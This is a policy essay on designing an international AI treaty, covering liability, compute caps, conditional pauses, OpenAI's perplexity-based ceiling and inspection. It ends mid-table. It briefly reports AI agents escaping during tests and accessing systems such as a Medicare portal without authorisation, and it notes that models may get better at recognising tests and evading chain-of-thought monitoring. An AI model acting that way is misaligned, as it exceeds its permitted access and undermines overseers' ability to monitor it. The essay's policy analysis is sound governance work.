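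In November Albanese promised such a law, with mandatory reporting and a regulator with the power to impose significant penalties, in a bill planned for 2027. The review behind the promise recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, according to the passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The review also proposed looking at a "failure to prevent" offence, which could mean prosecutors don't have to show what an agent intended. A national law of this kind has most force against developers that want Australian customers. Pressure has already had some effect. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports testimony by Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests and had told New South Wales of another case of improper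 access within 48 hours.

The Medicare breach was easy to trace because OpenAI kept the logs and reported itself. Most cross-border harm would be harder to prove. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model and gives patients wrong information. The local firm's liability is fairly clear, but it is not settled in law whether the American developer shares it. Tran argues that cause and negligence are harder to prove in the usual ways when systems are opaque and have many makers, which puts victims at a disadvantage. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove negligence, but they would still have to prove cause. A shared compensation fund could help with both problems, and Tran points to nuclear power and vaccine injury schemes as models. The International Law Commission also drew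 up principles in 2006 for sharing losses from hazardous activities, but states have not turned them into a treaty, and a United Nations note records only that the General Assembly "took note" of them.

Harm across borders supports demands for care, prompt warning and perhaps compensation, but it offers much less support for a share of profits or a vote. Every state has this claim, including one that refuses to join an AI treaty, so the leading states could not fairly offer ordinary care as a reward for abstaining from developing frontier AI.

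### What a state gives up by abstaining

Most countries could not build frontier AI in the next few years, so a US negotiator could reasonably ask why a country such as Paraguay should receive anything in return for promising not to build it.

The NPT offers a partial precedent for demands from states that could not build frontier AI anyway. Most of its early members could not have built a bomb, and the superpowers worried far more about countries such as West Germany, Japan and India, yet Articles IV and VI apply to every member alike. A state's promise also binds it for as long as the treaty lasts. As AI gets cheaper to build, a state that could not break its promise today might easily do so in ten years. Countries with strong AI industries below the frontier give up the most, because their promise already matters.

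A small state can also offer not to help developers evade the treaty. A developer that faced a compute cap at home could rent a data centre in a country outside the treaty, and chip smugglers need intermediaries, like the Singapore buyer in Hendrycks and colleagues' example. One government with spare electricity and no AI industry could undermine a cap by hosting a single large cluster. If it turns such customers away and admits inspectors, it gives up investment and provides something the leading states need, even if it could never train a model itself. This seems a sounder basis for compensation than a promise not to build AI that it could not build anyway.

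### What non-frontier states can withhold

The non-aligned states of the 1960s had little to withhold except their signatures, but states without frontier AI today can withhold several other things, some of which give them much more leverage than others.

| Leverage | Main holders | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | The Netherlands, Japan | American parts and export rules limit their freedom to sell |
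| Chip fabrication and memory | Taiwan, South Korea | Both rely on the United States for defence |
| Markets | The European Union, India, Brazil, Australia | Local users lose useful products, and Washington can retaliate |
| Minerals | Chile (copper), Congo and Rwanda (tantalum) | China dominates much of the refining |
| Energy and sites | Gulf states, Canada, Norway | Developers can build elsewhere, and the sites need imported chips |
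| Legitimacy and numbers | Any large coalition | The leading states can ignore it |

States without frontier AI have the most leverage in chipmaking equipment and fabrication. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and nobody could quickly replace it or Taiwan's chip factories. So far, though, this leverage has mostly served the United States, which pressed the Dutch government to restrict sales to China.

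Market power is easier to use. Australia refused OpenAI and Anthropic a copyright exemption for training their models and told them to negotiate licences with rights holders. But Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) notes that Washington had already criticised Australia's earlier rules for social media firms.

A state with no factories, mines or large market has only legitimacy as leverage. Gopal and Manjunath, two Indian academics writing in the Financial Express in 2026, argue that legitimacy counted for a good deal in the Cold War. They credit the eight non-aligned members of the Geneva disarmament committee with the 1962 compromise that led to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. That is generous, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated the final text among themselves in Moscow. Still, Gopal and Manjunath argue plausibly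 that neutral states can give two rivals a way to agree without losing face. They also want any country that signs an AI treaty and accepts inspection to be exempt from punitive controls on chip exports.

The strongest leverage belongs to a few rich countries, most of them American allies. The Netherlands or South Korea could trade its leverage for its own supply of AI, leaving poorer states with only their numbers to bargain with. The leading states might then need far fewer signatures than the superpowers did in 1968. A common position would make such deals harder, but none has formed yet. In September 2026, about twenty countries and the European Union called for an international body to set AI standards and enable verification. Gopal and Manjunath name Britain, Japan and India as the leading candidates to mediate between Washington and Beijing, but none of the three signed the call.

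## Safety standards the leading states would have to enforce at home

A state that agrees to hold back from developing frontier AI could first ask the United States and China to regulate their own developers. Both already owe other countries a duty of reasonable care, but governments have not agreed what that means for an AI company, and no outside body checks whether the duty is met. A treaty could set minimum safety rules, require each party to write them into national law, and penalise governments that fail to apply them. The NPT placed no comparable requirement on the five nuclear-weapon states.

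### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards with national regulators, then assess each country and certify those that meet them. National regulators would still license companies.

Governments would first agree on the standards, though a small group could go ahead if a wider agreement took too long. Each member would then pass a law to carry them out. In the paper's example, a developer needs a licence for each model it trains with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many models have since passed that threshold, so a treaty signed now would need a higher one or a very large regulator. The developer describes its data, hardware and training method in advance, and either the developer or an outside tester assesses the risks. The developer itself also needs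 a licence, as do data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. These data centres must turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models.

Next, the organization would audit the country to check that the law exists and that the regulator can enforce it. A state too small to run its own regulator could ask the organization to monitor its companies, but would still have to impose any penalties itself.

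A country that failed the audit would lose trade. Members would refuse AI products from any uncertified country, along with other goods whose supply chains involve its AI, and could also refuse to sell it advanced chips. Trager and colleagues argue that world trade law probably allows this if the restrictions are necessary for safety and do not discriminate arbitrarily. Governments usually dislike enforcing treaties, because the state that punishes a violator bears the burden while everyone else shares the benefit. The paper therefore proposes making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a government that did not apply them would risk losing its own certificate.

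Auditing governments rather than laboratories also protects commercial secrets. International staff who examined a laboratory closely enough to judge its safety might learn how it trains its models, and some states would want them to. On-site inspection would give stronger evidence but would carry that risk.

The scheme covers only civilian AI. A model that OpenAI trains for general sale would need a licence, while one built under the Pentagon's direct authority would not.

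### What aviation and money laundering show

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, writes safety standards for air travel and audits how well governments apply them. It cannot ground an airline, but its member governments can. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, checks whether foreign governments meet ICAO standards and can bar their airlines from the United States. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments, evaluates laws against money laundering and puts countries with weak laws on a "grey" or "black" list. Banks then treat business with those countries as riskier.

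Trager and colleagues illustrate the aviation system with two cases. Britain halted flights from an Egyptian airport in 2015, and ICAO helped Kyrgyzstan after an audit in 2016. Neither Egypt nor Kyrgyzstan had much power to resist. Larger states have responded in different ways.

In January 2014 the FAA found that India's aviation regulator fell short of ICAO standards, and it stopped Indian airlines from adding flights to the United States. India hired more inspectors, and the FAA restored its rating in April 2015. When sanctions required Russian airlines to return several hundred leased aircraft in 2022, Russia instead put them on its own register, although the Chicago Convention forbids registering an aircraft in two countries at once. ICAO declared a significant safety concern and Russia lost its seat on the governing council, but its airlines kept flying the planes.

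The FATF's record is similar. In June 2014 it publicly criticised Japan for not fixing serious gaps in its laws that a 2008 evaluation had found, and the Japanese parliament passed the missing laws that November. The United States received a poor mark in 2006 for letting people form companies without disclosing who owned them. Congress did not act until 2021, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from the new rule. The FATF never put the United States on either list.

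India and Japan needed access to foreign markets and could comply easily. Russia had already lost most of the access that other countries could threaten to withdraw. The United States was in the strongest position, because listing it would have meant asking the world's banks to treat the country that issues the dollar as suspect. A treaty that tried to discipline the United States over AI would face much the same difficulty.

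The paper also reports that the share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, though it acknowledges that money laundering itself is hard to measure. It cites a 2022 study which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended effects. This is decent evidence that certification spreads rules widely, but not much evidence about the two or three states that matter most for frontier AI.

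### What the standards might contain

A treaty would probably start with testing before release, since developers already test their models for dangerous skills such as helping with cyberattacks. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) warn in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that the science behind these tests is immature. Rewording a prompt can change the result significantly, and nobody can foresee every way a model might cause harm. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that such tests cannot certify a system as safe.

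A treaty might also require a safety case, a document in which the developer argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators of nuclear power and offshore oil already use them. The main question is who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear. Scholefield and colleagues contrast one researcher who assumes that policymakers must show a model to be dangerous with others who want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". Because the tests are so uncertain, the choice would decide many cases. Regulators would let nearly everything through if they had to prove danger, but could block nearly everything if they demanded firm proof of safety.

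Security rules for model weights are easier to write. An auditor can check who has access to the weights, how the developer stores them, and whether people hired to break in managed to copy them. The rules would also have to cover how developers test their agents, because several of the 2026 break-ins happened during such tests.

A requirement to report incidents would achieve little without a requirement to monitor for them, because developers can report only what they notice. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for AI, said in November 2026 that Brussels had received reports from the companies but still lacked an overall picture. She said Brussels had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

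All of these standards would quickly become outdated. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) doubt that an international body could keep up with the technology. Trager and colleagues give the example of a discovery that makes training ten times as efficient. A size threshold would then miss models as capable as those it used to catch, and the developer would not want to tell an international body about the discovery.

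### Duties that already bind frontier developers

The European Union and several American states already impose some of these duties.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum fine | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with stricter rules above 10²⁵ FLOP | Documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary; above the threshold, also risk assessment, outside testing, security and incident reports | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
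| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Published safety framework, report at release, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |

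Illinois has also passed a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). None of these laws requires developers to get a government licence before releasing a model.

For a developer with $20 billion in yearly turnover, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, 600 times what California can charge for one violation. The European Commission can also examine models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after these powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and which occurred in Europe. Virkkunen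 described such requests as the first step and said investigations could follow.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market, which would exclude the agents that escaped during tests. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If a court rejected the official's reading, the strictest law on frontier developers would not cover the kind of accident that most worried governments in 2026.

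In the United States, state AI laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them. Utah considered a bill much like California's, but in February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill failed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Congress has yet to pass a comprehensive law. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill for models above 10²⁶ FLOP, would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November one of its two sponsors proposed letting stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

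### What a treaty would add

A treaty would make it harder for governments to weaken their own rules. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026. The new law dropped many testing requirements, according to a privacy group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment software, to December 2027 and August 2028, but left the duties on general-purpose models in place. Neither government had to consult anyone abroad. Under a certification treaty, a country that cut its rules below the minimum would fail its next audit.

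The United States would also need a national law. California's rules cannot fulfil an American promise to other countries while the federal government is trying to overturn state AI laws, and the next governor could seek to repeal them. China regulates AI services offered to its public, but it has not promised other governments to maintain any particular standard. A treaty would hold both countries to the same minimum standards and let outsiders judge how well their regulators work.

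Foreign governments would gain most from receiving the warnings themselves. California's incident reports go to a state office, and European ones go to the Commission. Neither system would have obliged OpenAI to warn Australia about the Medicare breach. A treaty could require the regulator that receives a report to alert every affected country within a fixed number of hours.

These standards would probably not cover military AI. The EU AI Act excludes systems made solely for defence or national security, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds similar exemptions across the countries it studied. The leading states could meet every civilian standard while their armed forces built systems that foreign auditors could not ask about.

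### Whether the leading states would write their own rules

The United States and China would have a large role in drafting the standards, because their companies have most of the relevant knowledge and both governments could refuse to join a body they could not influence. Trager and colleagues accept this and suggest giving the most advanced AI states a larger say on the organization's board, much as the IAEA reserves seats for countries advanced in nuclear technology. They would also let the organization consider a standard that a state recommends without explaining the technical reasons. A leading state could use that option to propose rules that its own developers already meet or that only a very rich company could afford.

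Few people outside the leading laboratories know enough to set a threshold for dangerous models, but requiring companies to report a break-in within 72 hours, or governments to employ enough inspectors, does not take that expertise. Non-frontier states could insist on drafting rules like these themselves, and votes in the organization would help them. Europe has already written rules for companies based elsewhere, and both OpenAI and Anthropic signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

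### Whether anyone could refuse American AI

Trade penalties would be harder to impose on the United States. If it lost its certificate, members would have to stop buying American AI, which their hospitals, banks and software firms may rely on. Refusing every product made with the help of American AI would be close to impossible, since companies everywhere use it to write code. A government would hesitate to do so much damage to its own economy over a missed audit. Requiring members to enforce the penalties to keep their own certificates would not solve this. Trager and colleagues admit that if a key state left, others might follow until little of the agreement survived. The United States is the state whose departure would be most likely to have that effect.

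Export penalties have a similar weakness. American firms design most advanced AI chips, so threatening to withhold them would put pressure on almost any country except the United States. In practice, the scheme could discipline the non-frontier states far more than the leading ones.

A penalty on one company would be easier to carry out. If the EU suspended a single model, most customers could switch to a rival's, and the developer would lose revenue. A treaty could have members recognise each other's findings, so that a developer suspended in Europe for hiding an incident would also lose its customers in India and Brazil. Washington might still retaliate on the company's behalf. Suspensions would also have less effect on Chinese developers that publish their model weights, because customers can keep running models they have already downloaded.

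## Limits on the size and pace of frontier development

A developer could meet every safety standard in a treaty and still train a model far more capable than any before it. Some proposals would therefore restrict which models developers may build. A compute cap forbids training runs above a fixed number of FLOP. A conditional pause stops a project when official testers find its risk unacceptable. A capability ceiling forbids models beyond a measured level of ability, and rises as safeguards improve. Any of these would be the closest equivalent in AI to the nuclear powers' duty under Article VI. How much the leading states would give up under each limit depends mostly on when it starts to restrict them.

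### The compute caps

Miotti's proposal and the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues both set a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, along with lower thresholds. Miotti's safety rules begin at 10²¹ FLOP. In the MIRI draft, approval and monitoring begin at 10²² FLOP. The draft also limits further training of models that existed before the agreement to less than 10²³ FLOP, so that developers cannot keep improving the large models they already have.

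A cap of 10²⁴ operations is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much compute, and gpt-oss-120B, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download, took about five times as much. California's safety law applies only from 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the cap. Scher and colleagues chose a level at which they expected models to be harmless with the algorithms of mid-2025, and left some room for better algorithms. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, whereas a developer can estimate the number of operations in advance.

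The leading states would give up a great deal of expected growth in training compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and by 2030 it would reach roughly 3,000 times its present level if the trend continued. The MIRI draft reduces this loss a little by letting the technical body approve larger runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars, unless the United States or China objects.

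### Why a cap has to fall

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a cap that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP must fall to 10²⁴/gᵗ after t years to keep capability constant. Scher and colleagues use g = 3, a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. At that rate, the cap must fall to about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. If governments left it at 10²⁴, developers could after two years train models that would have needed 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start, more than twice what DeepSeek-R1 took.

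Most other estimates are close to three. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reaches about three from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about four in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a range of two to six. The lowest figure, about 1.6, comes from *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, which counts only better algorithms, holding data and model size fixed. The highest, 16 to 60, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a useful one.

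| Yearly efficiency gain | Cap needed after two years (FLOP) | Time until the cap falls to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 3.9 × 10²³ | 9.8 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²³ | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²² | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 years |

The last column matters because sixteen H100 chips can perform 10²² operations in about a week, and the MIRI draft leaves clusters of that size unmonitored. Once the cap fell to that level, anyone with such a cluster could break it undetected. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* describes a similar danger: if software improves fast enough, soon after frontier models can help novices make biological weapons, novices will be able to train such models themselves.

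It is hard to know which rate would apply under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that much of the measured gain came from training at ever larger scale, because new methods help large models more than small ones. If so, progress would slow once a cap limited every run to 10²⁴ FLOP, and the cap could be lowered more slowly. MIRI's much higher figure reflects how few resources later developers needed to match an existing capability. Part of that probably comes from training small models on the output of larger ones, which could bring a developer up to the level of the best existing model but would help much less in going beyond it. The high rates are therefore a better guide to how fast today's capabilities would spread, and the low ones to how fast the frontier would advance.

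Even for past models, estimates of how much capability rose each year within a fixed training budget vary widely. The highest estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) was sixteen times the lowest. Governments could not lower a cap by formula, so they would have to negotiate each cut.

Both treaties make it difficult to lower the cap. Miotti expects the cap to fall and puts it on the agenda of the yearly conference, but he leaves the adjustment to an agency that governments have not yet created. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change the cap immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it, so either country could reverse a reduction by withholding approval. A yearly review may also be too slow. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal by the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie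 Koessler to revise compute thresholds as often as every couple of months.

The MIRI draft's research ban is meant to slow this decay. Scher and colleagues worry about steady gains, but more about sudden ones that give no warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. The ban would be an unusual demand because governments would have to tell scientists what they may not study. It would also apply to universities in countries that have no frontier developer.

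### A pause when testers find a danger

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses a compute threshold only to decide which models need close attention. National AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models, would set and revise the threshold. For any model above it, they or another public body would run tests during training, at intervals the institutes approve, with some access to the model's inner workings. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk of misuse, malfunction or loss of control, the government concerned would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military models too. Unlike several other proposals, it would not let an international laboratory continue where companies had to stop.

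This arrangement is easier for a leading state to accept than a cap, because the state would bear only the cost of testing until the institutes found a danger. It also gives other countries less assurance, since they would have to trust the tests.

Those tests are difficult to turn into a decision. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Righetti, who points out that a model that passes a test of a dangerous skill is not necessarily dangerous, although one that fails is probably safe in that respect. A model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti suggests starting from the evidence that would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with the model's help. But such a trial could take months, and the developer would want to keep training in the meantime.

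The treaty also does not require a pause when the institutes cannot tell whether a model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to "be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but the duty to pause begins only when the institutes determine that it does. The authors admit that the tests are immature, so the institutes would be unable to reach either conclusion about many frontier models. A government under pressure from its own companies would probably let work on those models continue, and the American institute would often be judging the most valuable companies in the United States.

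The first developer to reach a dangerous capability would have to stop first, while its rivals could continue until their own models failed the same test. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives a small example. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at what it called "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Under a treaty, OpenAI would at least have known which tests its rivals had to pass.

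### OpenAI's rising ceiling

OpenAI published that document, its proposal for a capability ceiling, on 30 November 2026. Sam Altman wrote it with Greg Brockman, the company's president, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They propose limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, because developers might be unable to control a system they could no longer understand, even if it shared their aims. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

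OpenAI would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and better models score lower. A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. To measure perplexity, a developer gives the model text it has not seen before and records the probability p it assigned to each token that actually came next. The average of −ln p is the log-perplexity, and e raised to that power is the perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a log-perplexity of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens.

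In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay OpenAI published shortly before, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave log-perplexities for several of its models. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, these scores mean the models gave the right token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Seemingly small improvements in prediction have thus accompanied large changes in what the models can do. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, a probability of about 50%, though he does not know what they will be.

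Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour much better. Developers now monitor many models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects the main methods of checking whether models behave as intended to work less well as models improve, and models to get better at recognising tests. One condition for passing the first limit might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI's later proposal also makes the first threshold depend on whether people can monitor the model.

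Unlike a compute cap, a perplexity ceiling does not weaken as pre-training algorithms improve. A developer that trains more efficiently gets a lower perplexity from the same compute and so reaches the ceiling sooner. For this reason, an employee of METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, thinks perplexity is much better than compute alone (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

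Perplexity measures only pre-training, however. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models improved enormously. Most of the gain came from post-training and from teaching models to reason step by step, which Pachocki concedes does not lower perplexity. A developer could stop just short of the ceiling and keep improving its model for years.

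Companies' scores are also hard to compare. Each company uses its own test text and its own way of dividing text into tokens, and OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code. A treaty would need a common text that no developer had trained on, and someone both Washington and Beijing trusted to keep it secret. Pachocki adds that no model can reach zero, because text is never fully predictable, and that nobody knows the lowest achievable score. Near that limit, a small drop in perplexity would mean a larger gain in ability, so governments would have to set successive ceilings closer and closer together.

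OpenAI has not proposed a number for the first threshold or an enforcer. Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. If developers set the limit at the edge of the range that Pachocki expects to reach next, OpenAI would give up nothing at first, and would give something up later only if monitoring failed to improve. The proposal also asks for common standards among developers but includes no promise to other countries. A government that had agreed not to build frontier AI could fall further behind until the leading developers reached the limit, and the limit could then be raised on evidence from the companies it restricts.

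### What the nuclear powers limited

The nuclear powers cite their arms control treaties as evidence that they have at least partly carried out Article VI. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 predates the NPT, but several later agreements fit the claim. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze the number of American and Soviet ballistic missile launchers in 1972. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Scher and colleagues calculate that this required each to withdraw more than 4,000 warheads.

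The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 now, although governments made many of these cuts outside any treaty. Negotiations have a weaker record. The complete test ban that non-aligned states wanted in the 1960s opened for signature only in 1996 and has not come into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Britain, France and China have never accepted numerical limits on their arsenals.

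SALT I is the closest parallel to a compute cap. It limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both superpowers spent the 1970s fitting more warheads to the missiles they were allowed to keep. A cap on FLOP that ignored better algorithms would fail in the same way. The 1963 test ban treaty allowed underground tests because the parties could not reliably detect them. For the same reason, an AI treaty is likely to restrict large training runs more tightly than research, which can be done without big data centres and is harder to detect.

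Most of these agreements suited both superpowers, which wanted to restrain each other and save money. Other countries did not help set the limits. The United States and China could agree on a cap in the same way, and it might make everyone safer. But non-frontier states would have little reason to see it as a concession to them unless they could help decide how far and how fast the cap fell.

### Who pays for a freeze

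Suppose a treaty pauses or caps development at the level of the leader's best model, when the follower is seven months behind and both are improving at the same steady pace. The follower could continue for seven months before it had to stop, or fourteen if chip controls halved its speed. The leader would give up all further progress from the first day, while the follower would give up nothing until it had caught up.

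If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, their combined effect grows fifteenfold a year, so a seven-month lead is worth about five times the compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

An American official could therefore object that a freeze gives the advantage away. The loss might be smaller than this calculation suggests, because the follower probably learns a good deal by studying the leader's models, and its progress might slow as the gap closed. A limit on training would also leave the leader free to run more copies of its models, and the United States has far more AI chips than China. Most of the sacrifice would still fall on the leader at first. Whether that sacrifice is worth making depends on how dangerous the next models are, and if MIRI is right about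 superintelligence, there is no benefit in being seven months closer to it.

The opposite objection is that a freeze locks in the leaders' advantage. Whether it does depends on where the limit is set and whether it covers existing models. The MIRI draft sets the cap far below the frontier and lets owners keep the models they have already trained. A follower seven months behind could not catch up, because the cap would forbid training runs as large as those the leader had already completed. The gap would last until the leader's older models lost their value or someone stole them. Under Miotti's ban on possession, the leader would lose its largest models and therefore its lead.

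Countries further behind would gain most from a limit at the leader's present level if they were free to build up to it. Scher and colleagues suggest that without global enforcement the next closest country could catch up with the United States and China in perhaps a couple of years. A treaty modelled on the NPT would ask that country to promise not to close the gap, although the country would still benefit because the freeze would stop the gap from growing.

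Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 in support of caps. Under it, the United States, Britain and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, so there is precedent for strong states giving up weapons they already have. But the treaty also held Japan's battle fleet to three-fifths of the tonnage allowed to Britain or the United States. Many Japanese officers regarded the ratio as a humiliation, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

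## Outside inspection of the leading states' laboratories and data centres

Other countries would have little reason to trust a compute cap unless someone could check that the United States and China obeyed it. The NPT is a poor model for this, because Article III requires international inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. Several industrial countries objected in 1967, and President Lyndon Johnson responded by offering American civilian nuclear plants for inspection. All five nuclear-weapon states eventually made similar offers, but the IAEA has inspected very few of the plants.

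### Johnson's offer

A history of the treaty talks, declassified by the U.S. Department of State (2018), records American allies' views on the draft article. Roberto Gaja, a senior Italian diplomat, said that Italy's constitution prohibited treaties that imposed obligations without an adequate return. He also feared that France would escape European nuclear controls and draw investment away from its neighbours. Canada was ready to drop its objection to discrimination if the United States and Britain publicly agreed to accept safeguards on their own peaceful activities.

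The Soviet Union would not make the same promise, and American officials thought that insisting on inspections there would block the whole article. Yet Soviet negotiators did not trust Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, to inspect its own members, and dismissed its work as "self-inspection".

Johnson made his offer public on 2 December 1967. According to Arms Control Wonk's *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013), he said the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". The IAEA could inspect all American nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance. The offer covered more than 80 reactors and left out six, all in military establishments, according to The Press' *Nuclear Treaty Appeals* (1967).

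Each of the five nuclear-weapon states later signed a voluntary-offer agreement with the IAEA. The American and British agreements broadly follow Johnson's promise, while the other three are narrower. The American government presents its agreement as proof that inspection does not put other countries' plants at an economic disadvantage. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian plants, has listed more than 250 facilities that the IAEA may choose to inspect, according to NRC's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*. The IAEA inspected twelve of them between 1980 and 2020, and NRC's *Implementing IAEA Safeguards* records that it selected none in the last ten of those years.

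In 2024 only ten facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states were under IAEA safeguards or held safeguarded material, according to Hiroshima Prefecture (2026). France and Britain had three each, China two, and Russia and the United States one each. IAEA inspectors made ten visits, totalling 61 person-days, to three of the 17 French sites open to them. Worldwide, the agency worked at more than 1,300 facilities that year.

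The IAEA inspects few sites in the five nuclear-weapon states largely because of cost. In 1996 an American laboratory estimated that inspecting all nuclear material in those states and in India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 person-days a year, when the agency was using 8,200. For years the agency added sites in the nuclear-weapon states only if there was a specific benefit or a government paid. It inspects a Chinese enrichment plant because Russia, which supplied the plant, required it.

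The IAEA also learns little from these visits. Inspecting an American power station reveals almost nothing about American weapons, because the United States may lawfully make bomb material elsewhere. Arms Control Wonk argues that inspection would clearly be worth the cost if the nuclear powers promised to stop producing material for weapons. An AI treaty that limited what the leading states could build would give inspectors a similar promise to check. Without such limits, inspections of their data centres would be largely symbolic.

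### What inspectors could check

Inspectors in a leading AI state would need several methods, which differ a good deal in how much they expose.

| Method | What inspectors see | Likely inspectors | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring and counting chips | Number, type and place of chips | An international agency, with tips from intelligence services | Size and layout of data centres | Counting is simple, finding hidden chips is hard |
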